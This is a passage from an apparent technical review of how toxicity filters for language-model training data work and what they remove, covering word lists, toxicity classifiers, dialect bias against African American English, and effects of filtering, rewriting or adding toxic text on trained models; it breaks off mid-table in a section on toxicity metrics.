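| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 938 |

If a corpus started with equal numbers of AAE and White-aligned pages, filtering with the list would leave 62 AAE pages for every 100 White-aligned ones. One likely reason is that the list includes the form of the anti-Black slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

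After filtering, African American English (AAE) made up 0.07% of C4, or about 255,000 pages, and White-aligned English made up 97.8%. The removal rate implies that there were about 440,000 AAE pages before filtering. Most of the pages the list removed were in White-aligned English because most pages in the corpus were.

The rarity of AAE also makes the 42% less certain. If the model had misclassified 0.05% of the roughly 380 million White-aligned pages as AAE, those 190,000 pages would make up over two-fifths of the AAE category. The model was built from tweets, which are much shorter and more informal than most web pages. It also assigns each page the most probable dialect, even when that probability is low.

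The measurement may also be circular. The model infers dialect from vocabulary, so if it associates some of the listed words with AAE, it may assign pornographic pages to AAE whoever wrote them. The list would then remove those pages and inflate the AAE removal rate. These problems could change the figures considerably, but they would have to be severe to account for the whole gap between 42% and 6.2%.

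Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text. Their evidence supports this for lists like the one they studied, used with a rule that removes any page containing a listed word. The recommendation less clearly applies to a shorter list of slurs, or to a rule based on the share of a page's words that are on the list, since either would remove different pages.

### Seven filters on the same text

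A study of one filter can't show whether another would remove the same text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared how seven filters affected mentions of particular people. They used five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. Software found the names and matched them to a dataset, built mainly from the public database Wikidata, that records the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions on average.

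Two of the filters were word lists: the Shutterstock list from C4, and the version of Hatebase that Davidson and colleagues had refined. Three were toxicity classifiers:

- Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.8
- profanity-check, an open-source tool, also with a threshold of 0.8
- a simple FastText classifier for hate speech, trained on Jigsaw's comments

*The Pile* (2021), which describes a large training corpus, notes that the profanity-check classifier was trained on lists of profanities and toxic Wikipedia comments. The classifier works only for English and flags the German word "die", which means "the".

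The last two filters select for quality rather than against toxicity. They keep pages that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Developers have sometimes used such filters to make training data cleaner in general.

The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities in the West such as African Americans.

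| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
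| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested word lists and toxicity classifiers, most of which removed more mentions of women than of men. They conclude that this pattern is consistent, but Perspective showed almost no difference between the four groups (Western women, Western men, post-colonial women and post-colonial men), and the Hatebase list removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women.

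The occupations of the people removed help explain the pattern. Among Western women, the filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, although "pornographic actor" was not one of the five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Among post-colonial women, "model" appeared in the top five only after filtering. The filters seem to react to sexual content, which on the web is more often about women. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing this content is not necessarily bad.

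Post-colonial origin made no consistent difference, and the Shutterstock list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial men than of Western men. The finding about AAE in C4 concerned how authors write, while these figures concern whom they write about, so the two results are compatible. The rates here are lower than C4's because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists to single sentences, whereas C4's creators removed any page that contained a listed word.

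The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, which has more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners. It doesn't count references to groups, such as "Muslims" or "gay men", so it can't show whether the filters remove discussion of minorities.

#### How little the filters overlap

The five words that each list matched most often suggest that the two lists are looking for different things.

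| List | Most frequent matches |
|---|---|
| Shutterstock | dick, sex, porn, ass, nude |
| Hatebase | slave, married to, blacks, dykes, of white |

The researchers describe the first list as focused on pornography and the second on racism and misogyny, but some of the matches probably fit neither description. "Married to" is not hateful in any ordinary sentence, and "slave" is hard to avoid in a history of slavery. Since every sentence in the test named somebody, some matches for "dick" were presumably the name Dick.

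The classifiers also disagreed. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences and FastText flagged 77%, so both flagged most of them. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of FastText's sentences, about 950, which is a quarter of the sentences that at least one of the two flagged.

Part of the difference comes from thresholds. A lower threshold for Perspective would have produced more flags and perhaps less agreement. But thresholds don't fully explain the difference between profanity-check and FastText, because the two tools flagged similar numbers of sentences but mostly different ones. Replacing one with the other would change most of what a developer removes from the training data.

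#### Quality is a poor substitute

The quality filters removed far more text, but they kept a larger share of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged than of sentences overall. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and, of the flagged ones, 93.5% according to the paper's text or 90.5% according to its table. This mismatch appears in both the first version of the paper, from 2025, and the version published in January 2026.

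With either figure, both filters were less likely to remove a flagged sentence than an unflagged one, so the text they kept had a slightly higher share of flagged sentences than before. This may be because well-written news stories and biographies also mention sex, violence and racism. If so, some of the flags were false alarms, and keeping those sentences was right.

### What the filters leave in

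C4's word filter would remove a page with the complaint about mosquito bites (sentence A) but could keep a page with the remark about black doctors (sentence B), or with any other prejudice that avoids the listed words. Dodge and colleagues say this of innuendo and subtle slights, but they did not measure how much of either remains in C4.

Other researchers have found signs that hostile text got through. Orr reports that the *Washington Post* found text from white-supremacist and anti-trans websites in C4, along with 72,000 occurrences of "swastika", which is on the list and so should not appear in C4 at all. However, text from a hostile site is not always hostile, and many museum guides contain the word "swastika".

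*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compares two ways of finding toxic text in C4, which had already been filtered with a word list. Searching for words from a lexicon of offensive terms found them in only 0.01% of the documents, which is unsurprising after that filtering. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and Twitter data flagged 5.75%. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have picked up subtleties that the word list missed.

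The classifier flagged toxic language of all kinds, so the 5.75% is not an estimate of polite prejudice. False alarms could also inflate the figure, because one flagged sentence was enough to label a document toxic. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless sentences, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5.8% of harmless 20-sentence documents.

Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison can't settle the question either, because they counted a sentence as harmful only if at least one of their filters had flagged it. A prejudiced sentence that all the filters missed would count as harmless.

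Classifiers that score whole documents may also miss an openly hostile paragraph in a long one. *Pile of Law* (2022), a study of 256 gigabytes of legal text, found that toxicity filters often disagreed. It also found that adding surrounding text to a passage lowered its toxicity score by 55 to 57 percentage points, even when the passage was toxic by any definition.

To measure polite prejudice directly, people would have to read a random sample of filtered text and write down any demeaning claim it implies, as ElSherief and colleagues' annotators did with tweets. This would be expensive. If one page in 1,000 contained such a claim, annotators would have to read 10,000 pages to find about ten, and even trained annotators would disagree about some of them.

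### Scoring discrimination instead of words

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) used a very different definition to build a filter for Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, mostly books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. Existing filters worked poorly on this text. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal. A modern toxicity classifier gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army".

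The researchers instead scored each text from 0 to 3 on five scales: racial or national bias, gender and sexuality bias, religious bias, disability bias, and violence and abuse.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, without promoting them |
| 1 | Implies a biased belief or suggests violence without saying so |
| 2 | Clearly expresses a biased belief, but not very aggressively |
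| 3 | Promotes hatred, calls for violence or argues persuasively for a stereotype |

Annotators ignored slurs and offensive terms because the aim was to detect implied bias without reacting to particular words. Sentence A would score 0 on all of these scales and sentence B would score at least 1 for racial bias, the opposite of what a profanity definition implies. The personal insult in sentence F doesn't clearly fit any of the scales.

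Of these studies, Arnett and colleagues' work comes closest to measuring implicit prejudice in training text. In most of their datasets, fewer than 5% of the texts scored above 0 on any given scale other than violence. These figures include open bigotry as well as implied bias, and results from old books and newspapers are a poor guide to the modern web.

The large number of labels also makes them seem more reliable than they are. People labelled only 15 passages, which the researchers used to choose a language model and refine its instructions. The chosen model, Llama 3.1, then labelled two million texts. It was very sensitive to descriptions of violent events, so a sober account of a battle might score above 0. The researchers used about 640,000 of its labels to train a small classifier called Celadon, which is over 40 times faster. Celadon's accuracy, weighted to account for the rarity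 of some scores, was between 70% and 75% when measured against Llama's labels rather than people's.

#### What happens after scoring

Historical text is scarce, so Arnett and colleagues did not want to delete much of it. They added up the five scores and chose one of three treatments.

- With a total of 3 or less and no single score of 3, the text stays as it is.
- With a total of 4 to 6, or a 3 on one scale and 0 on the rest, Llama adds a warning that explains what may be harmful.
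- With a total of 7 or more, Llama rewrites the text to remove the toxicity.

The rules are lenient towards prejudice against a single group. A newspaper column that clearly expresses contempt for immigrants, but isn't biased in other ways, scores 2 and stays unchanged. Two scales can add up to at most 6, so Llama rewrites a text only if it has points on at least three scales. A pamphlet that calls for racial violence could score 3 for race and 3 for violence and still get only a warning.

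Polite prejudice can stay in the training data even when a classifier recognises it, if the rules for using the classifier's scores allow it. Arnett and colleagues deliberately chose high thresholds, partly because both Llama and Celadon can be oversensitive, and they expect other developers to choose their own. Adding warnings to a text also preserves the historical record better than rewriting it, because rewriting would train future models on sentences that appear to be from the 19th century but aren't.

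### What open model builders do now

Some developers of recent open models filter training data with classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data. *Dolma* (2024) describes a three-trillion-token corpus built for the OLMo models. Its builders trained two FastText classifiers on Jigsaw's labelled comments, one for hate and one for "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. A threshold of 0.4 would remove between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 would remove between 29.1% and 34.9%. The builders appear to have used 0.4. They also took the unusual precaution of checking how often the classifier flagged English from different countries, but this check would not necessarily reveal a problem with AAE.

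*Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) gives some idea of what remained. It searched a later version, Dolma 1.7, for texts from three hate speech test sets, counting a match if the whole text or any 13 consecutive words appeared. It found 55.6% of the test tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, 60.0% of those from HatEval and 33.7% of those from HateXplain. The search was meant to check whether models had already seen the test questions, not to test the filter. Many of the texts are not hateful, and some may have entered Dolma in copies of the datasets. Still, a model trained on Dolma has presumably seen many offensive tweets.

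Later OLMo models select web pages differently. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2 used web pages from DCLM-Baseline, the top 10% of a larger collection as ranked by a quality classifier. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing pages with banned words in their web addresses, which took out about 1% of the pool, while all the rule-based steps together removed 76%. Filtering by address takes little compute and probably works well on pornographic sites, but it can't detect a hateful comment on an ordinary news site.

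*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a collection of openly licensed text, reuses Dolma's two classifiers and gives a threshold of 0.1 for some sources. This flags more text than a threshold of 0.4, but the published sizes before and after filtering reflect all the filters together, so they don't show how much text was removed for toxicity. The collection includes material, such as patents, that is very unlike the online comments the classifiers were trained on.

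#### New classifiers from old newspapers

*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open model whose builders used Arnett and colleagues' labels instead of Jigsaw's. They trained classifiers for nine languages, adding a dataset of sexist comments for Chinese, and removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. The filter therefore removes 5% of a language's documents whether 1% or 10% of them are toxic.

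Apertus's builders counted a text as toxic if its total score was above 0, because there were few examples with higher scores. Arnett and colleagues would leave many of those texts unchanged. In the data used to train Celadon, 36% of the texts scored above 0 for violence, 12% for religious bias, 7% each for racial and gender bias, and 2% for disability bias. A classifier trained with this threshold therefore learns much more about violence than about prejudice. It may also work less well on modern websites than on the old books and newspapers in its training data.

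The English filter covered less of the training text than the 5% suggests. The builders did not apply it to code, mathematics or two collections of educational web pages, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, which they considered clean enough. These two collections supplied all the English web pages in the first, fourth and fifth of the five training stages. Stranisci and Hardmeier's results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that these pages were clean enough, although those results come from different quality filters and an educational one might do better.

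The table summarises the four projects' filters for web pages and similar text.

| Source | Filter | Threshold | Removed by this filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dolma* | Two classifiers trained on Jigsaw's labels | Apparently 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% |
| *The Common Pile v0.1* | The same two classifiers | 0.1 for some sources | Not given separately |
| *Apertus* | Classifiers trained on Arnett and colleagues' labels | Top 5% in each language | 5%, with exemptions |
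| *Olmo 3* | Banned words in web addresses | Any match | About 1% |

Dolma's and Apertus's filters each remove roughly one document or passage in twenty, but they may remove different kinds of text. Dolma's filter was trained on rude comments from Wikipedia, and Apertus's was trained mainly on historical descriptions of violence and bias.

#### Jigsaw's definition in other tools

Jigsaw has also influenced classifiers it did not build. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining datasets, describes a toxicity classifier designed to reproduce Perspective's scores. On 50,000 documents from Common Crawl, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's. Developers can therefore keep filtering with a similar classifier after Perspective closes.

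*CuratorKIT* (2026) uses Detoxify to filter data for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and hold conversations. Detoxify scores each example on six kinds of toxicity. By default, CuratorKIT accepts an example if its highest score is below 0.1 and rejects it if that score is above 0.5. It can send examples that fall in between to a large language model for a second check.

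This saves money, but the language model receives only the cases with intermediate Detoxify scores. The tool would immediately reject the harmless complaint about a "stupid essay". It would also immediately accept a politely prejudiced example that scored below 0.1. The documentation suggests raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal and social science texts, which would reduce unnecessary language model checks but let more examples through without one.

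#### Builders who don't disclose their filters

Most of what is known about filtering comes from projects that publish their methods. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, and list ten models whose reports did not mention any filter for harmful pretraining data, including GPT-4, an early version of Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Their developers may have used filters without reporting them.

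Other reports mention filtering but give few details. The report on Google's Gemma models says the company used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content, and the Gemini report refers to the company's own policies. Without knowing the classifier, the labels it was trained on and the threshold, outsiders can't tell which definition of harm Google applied, or whether the filters removed more text in some dialects than in others.

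The review covers reports up to 2024, so it can't show what the same companies disclose about their current models. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers were becoming less open about filtering and had shifted their attention from cleaning pretraining data to correcting models afterwards.

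## How filtering changes the trained model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. If it sees fewer insults, it will give them a lower probability and produce them less often. But it will also learn less about what insults look like, so filtering can make it worse at recognising toxic text. If the filter flags one group's language too often, the model may also become worse at handling that language. The size of these effects may depend on the filter's definition of toxicity, so a result for a word list may not hold for a filter based on intent or implied prejudice.

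### Less toxic output, weaker detection

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of two large corpora, C4 and the Pile. They started from C4 without its word-list filter so they could separately test that filter, which reflects a profanity definition. Their other toxicity filter removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective, which follows Jigsaw's reader-effect definition. They also reversed this filter, removing the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores.

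To measure toxic generation, the researchers gave each model the openings of web texts and prompts about gender, race and religion, then used Perspective to score its output. To measure detection, they trained each model further on labelled examples from Social Bias Frames, ToxiGen and DynaHate, a dataset of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, and tested how well the model ranked toxic texts above harmless ones. The table shows average changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

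| What the filter removed | Text kept | Toxic generation | Detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest Perspective scores | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Perspective above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Perspective above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Perspective above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Perspective above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
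| Perspective above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any page with a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | Not given |

Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic generation by 35% and toxicity detection by less than 2%, which many developers would consider a good trade-off. Longpre and colleagues still recommend prioritizing detection, because developers can reduce toxic output later by other means. The researchers trained only one model on each version of the data, so differences of about a point may be noise.

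Having less text can't fully explain the losses, because the reversed filter also removed text but improved detection and question answering. A quality filter that kept pages resembling Wikipedia and books removed 9% to 54% of C4 and raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters tend to keep the sentences that toxicity filters flag.

The models' ability to detect toxic speech also declined unevenly. Under the strictest filter, the ranking score (100 is perfect) fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest part of DynaHate, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen. ToxiGen consists almost entirely of implicit toxicity, so perhaps the filter left enough polite prejudice in C4 for the models to learn from. The further training on ToxiGen may also have taught them its patterns regardless of what they had seen before.

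### Human ratings of filtered models

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered a version of C4 that had already gone through a profanity word list, so the filtering combined a profanity definition of toxicity with Perspective's. They set Perspective thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filtered version.

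The researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective. For toxic prompts, the rate fell from 87% without the extra filtering to 63%, 56% and 41%. For non-toxic prompts, it fell from 44% to 28%, 20% and 17%.

They then asked people to rate 300 continuations from each model, with at least three raters for each. The raters agreed that filtering had reduced toxicity on average. After the strongest interventions, which also steered or filtered the output, some continuations still scored above 0.75 on Perspective, but the raters considered most of these harmless. Many of the false alarms mentioned an identity. When the model with the strictest filter produced continuations that scored above 0.5 on Perspective, 30.2% of them contained the word "gay".

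A larger share of false alarms is partly to be expected when toxic texts are rare, as on a site with few toxic comments. A developer who keeps filtering until the toxicity score reaches zero may therefore remove harmless mentions of gay people instead of toxicity.

The filters also made the models worse at predicting text. Researchers measure this with the loss, the average of −ln *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 16%. On the most toxic documents, the loss rose by 0.9 and the typical probability fell by about 59%. Overall, this model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

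Welbl and colleagues also found a modest drop in toxicity detection. The F1 of a classifier that used the model's internal activations fell from 0.78 without the extra filtering to 0.73 with the strictest filter. Longpre and colleagues later confirmed the drop on three other datasets.

### Effects on dialect and identity

Filtering raised the loss more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. It also raised the loss more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among the ethnic groups that Welbl and colleagues compared, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans.

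By Perspective's scores, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 72% of AAE prompts and 59% of white-aligned ones, and the strictest filter reduced these figures to 22% and 14%. But people who rated 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect found no clear difference between the dialects, before or after filtering.

A small change in loss doesn't prove that a model still serves a group well. Welbl and colleagues show this for a filter that checks finished texts instead of training data. If it accepts at least a share *ε* of the texts a model writes, it can raise the loss per token of a text with *n* tokens by at most

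−(ln *ε*) / *n*

For a 100-token text and a filter that accepts one text in a hundred, the limit is 0.046. Such a filter could block nearly everything a model wrote about women while barely changing the loss.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) examined the same problem in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It tested four ways of making the model less toxic, all of which relied on comments labelled according to Jigsaw's definition. Only one trained the model on filtered text, the comments labelled non-toxic. Two others steered the model as it wrote, and the fourth generated ten texts and kept the least toxic.

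The researchers compared non-toxic tweets in AAE with tweets in white-aligned English that had about the same content. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity rose more for AAE than for white-aligned English with each of the three methods that affect it. It also rose more for tweets that mentioned minorities. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 for tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". As the researchers increased the strength of the other steering method, perplexity for AAE went from about three times that for white-aligned English to almost 400 times.

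These extreme figures come from steering, so they shouldn't count as evidence against filtering. The model trained on filtered comments was the only one that crowd workers did not rate as less fluent than GPT-2. But like the others, it went off topic more often after AAE prompts than after white-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to the labels, which associate African American English (AAE) and minorities with toxicity. Training data limited to comments labeled "non-toxic" therefore contains less AAE and fewer mentions of minorities. Filters built on better labels might do less harm. Longpre and colleagues did not remeasure the effect on AAE, and both 2021 studies used models far weaker than current ones, so it is unclear how large the problem is today.

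### Adding toxic text on purpose

Developers now rarely release a model without post-training, which also teaches it to avoid harmful output, so the important measure is how toxic the model is after post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model trained on more toxic text can be easier to correct.

Their argument starts from the way models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

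*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, for *j* ≠ *i*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. Suppose that toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with religion. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units along the direction for religion, and the model may write about religion less well. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect would be a quarter as large.

In a tiny artificial model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the other concepts, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of it. They expected toxicity to behave the same way in a real language model.

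To test this, they trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for extreme content. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps and trained two models at each level. They counted all 4chan text as toxic and all of C4 as clean, although 4chan has harmless posts and C4's word list lets politely worded prejudice through.

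The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each of the model's attention heads (the components that combine information from different words) to predict whether people had judged a ToxiGen sentence toxic. In the model trained with 25% 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The average gain was small, but more heads had highly accurate probes, and those heads are the most useful for correcting a model.

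Of the corrections they tested, Li and colleagues studied steering most closely. It shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, fine-tuning on good examples, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives Perspective toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, for a model trained only on C4 and one trained with 10% 4chan text.

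| Correction | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, with 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic before correction but less toxic after every type of correction. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and less well above that. General ability hardly changed, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were only 31% to 33%, where guessing would give 25%, so they are weak evidence about lost knowledge.

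Steering had a stronger effect overall on the model with 4chan text, including on text quality, which explains part of its advantage. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, but raised the C4 model's loss only from 2.60 to 2.88. At a similar loss, the advantage on RealToxicityPrompts disappears. The 4chan model scored 14.3 with medium steering (a loss of 2.85), and the C4 model scored 13.3 with strong steering (2.88). On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was still clearly ahead, at 8.2 against 19.8.

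Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, because it comes from models of this size trained on about 20 to 26 billion tokens. They also did not train a control model on an equal amount of informal but harmless forum text, so some of the benefit may come from more varied language. The result still gives developers a good reason to test a model after correction before deciding how strictly to filter. It is less reassuring for anyone who publishes a model's weights, since users could remove the correction and be left with the more toxic version.

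In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) keep toxic passages in the training text but avoid rewarding the model for predicting them. The model still has to predict the harmless words that follow, such as a reply to an insult, so it needs to make sense of the insult. They report that the model recognizes toxic text better and doesn't produce more of it. This could avoid the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found, but someone must still decide which words are toxic.

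### Rewriting instead of removing

Rewriting a toxic passage could preserve its information without training the model on the hostile wording. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in three steps on a hate speech dataset.

1. They prompted a language model to rewrite each text without toxicity but with the same meaning.
2. They trained a second, smaller model on the original hate speech. Whenever this model favoured a word much more than the first one did, they lowered the word's score, so the rewriting model was less likely to choose it.
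3. They generated several versions and kept the one with the highest value of 0.5(1 − *t*) + 0.5*s*, where *t* is its toxicity score from Detoxify and *s* is its similarity in meaning to the original.

The paper describes toxicity broadly, as offensive, hateful or biased content, but Detoxify's version of Jigsaw's definition helps decide which text survives.

Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten texts. For GPT-2 XL, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Detoxify fell from 54% to 18%. (The abstract gives the starting point as 42%, which is a rival method's result.) For prompts about disability, which the rewritten texts did not cover, the chance fell from 40% to 19%. Rewriting with the prompt alone lowered the figure on the main test only to 48%, so most of the improvement came from the second step.

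The fine-tuned model's writing became more repetitive, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.46 to 0.22. Its MMLU score dropped by one point. Detoxify was used both to help choose the rewritten texts and to score the resulting model, so the measured fall in toxicity may be larger than human raters would find. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and did not compare rewriting the hate speech with deleting it.

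A writer can remove the toxicity from a hateful sentence and keep everything it claims if toxicity means profanity, but not if it means implied prejudice, because then the claim itself is toxic. For example, a polite rewrite of a racist rant about Black doctors might well be sentence B, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference".

The formula for choosing a version can favour such a result. Suppose that one rewrite keeps the prejudice, with a toxicity score of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.90, and another drops it, with scores of 0.02 and 0.60. The formula gives the first 0.90 and the second 0.79, so it selects the prejudiced version.

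*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares rewriting toxic sentences with deleting them, in small models trained on limited text. A classifier-style definition of "toxic or hateful" covered 3.39% of the sentences. When Llama 3.3 rewrote these sentences, the models' general performance improved slightly, but their social bias fell only a little. Deleting the sentences reduced bias significantly and slightly harmed performance. The researchers suggest that the rewritten sentences may have introduced Llama's own biases. Another possible reason is that the rewriting kept prejudiced claims along with the rest of the meaning.

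Rewriters can avoid this by changing the message. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Llama 3.1 turned harmful web text into passages that explain its risks or why its claims are misleading, as part of a dataset of over 100 billion tokens. This approach seems better suited to prejudice, but it gives the rewriting model more influence over what the next model learns. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a sufficiently capable general-purpose model can rewrite toxic text for training without a specialised detoxification tool, so the method is becoming easier to use.

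### Separating the definition from the amount removed

To choose between definitions, a developer needs an experiment that removes the same amount of text under each one. None of these studies did exactly this, but Longpre and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. On C4, the word list kept 78.6% of the text, while the Perspective filter kept 85.8% at a threshold of 0.7 and 75.8% at 0.5. A straight line between the two Perspective results gives an estimate for a Perspective filter that keeps 78.6%. The same calculation works for the Pile, where the list kept 70.7%.

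| Corpus | Toxic generation, word list | Toxic generation, Perspective (estimate) | Detection, word list | Detection, Perspective (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | −25.6% | −31.9% | −1.8% | −1.7% |
| The Pile | −28.0% | −28.8% | −1.6% | −2.1% |

The Perspective filter reduced toxic generation a little more than the other filter on C4 and about as much on the Pile, but it had an advantage because Perspective also scored the output. With one model for each filter, these figures are not good evidence that the two definitions lead to different models.

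But the two filters may have removed much of the same text, which would make this a weak test. A Perspective threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the text in Longpre and colleagues' version of C4. In Welbl and colleagues' version, which the word list had already filtered, only 0.6% of documents scored that high. The teams may have scored documents differently, and the first figure measures text while the second counts documents, but such a large gap suggests that the list had already removed most of what Perspective would flag.

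*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* includes a control for the amount of text removed. Deleting non-toxic sentences lowered performance as much as deleting the same number of toxic ones, but it reduced bias less. The drop in performance therefore came from losing text, while the extra reduction in bias came from removing toxic sentences specifically. This supports filtering by content in general, but it doesn't show whether removing profanity, hostility or prejudice caused the extra reduction.

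Developers can only extrapolate how filters based on intent or implied prejudice would change a model, so the following predictions are plausible guesses. If filtering works mainly by making certain text rarer, a filter for polite prejudice should reduce stereotypes in a model's output more than a word list does, but it might also make the model worse at detecting them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) recommends distinguishing harmful intent from educational content, and a filter that spares discussion and quotation in this way might harm detection less.

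A small-scale test of the four definitions would be feasible. Researchers could train models on data filtered by a classifier for each definition, and on data with documents removed at random for comparison. The filters could follow the rule in *Apertus* of removing the highest-scoring 5% of documents, adjusted so that every version loses the same amount of text. Three models for each of the five versions would make 15. At the size Li and colleagues used, each model would need 16 graphics processors for up to 12 hours, so the training would take at most 2,880 processor-hours. People would then have to judge the models' output under all four definitions, since a single toxicity score would favour the filter that shares its definition.

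## How the definition changes a model's measured toxicity

Researchers usually report a language model's toxicity as a single number. The number depends on the definition behind the classifier that scores the model's output, so two evaluators can rank the same models differently from the same text.

A typical measurement has five steps.

1. The evaluator collects prompts, often the openings of sentences from the web.
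2. The model writes several continuations of each prompt, which differ because it chooses words partly at random.
3. A classifier gives each continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1.
4. The evaluator sets a threshold, often 0.5, at which a continuation counts as toxic.
5. The evaluator condenses the scores into one figure.

Four such figures are common. Average toxicity is the mean of all the scores, and the toxic fraction is the share of continuations that reach the threshold. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that reaches it. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. With *n* prompts, *k* continuations of each, and a score *t*ᵢⱼ for continuation *j* of prompt *i*, it is

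(1/*n*) Σᵢ max(*t*ᵢ₁, …, *t*ᵢₖ)

### The same outputs, ranked in opposite order

In this invented example, two models each write two continuations of two prompts. One model's continuations contain swearing but are harmless, and the other's are polite but prejudiced. The last two columns give scores from a classifier that responds to profanity and one that responds to implied prejudice.

| Model | Prompt and continuation | Profanity score | Prejudice score |
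|---|---|---|---|
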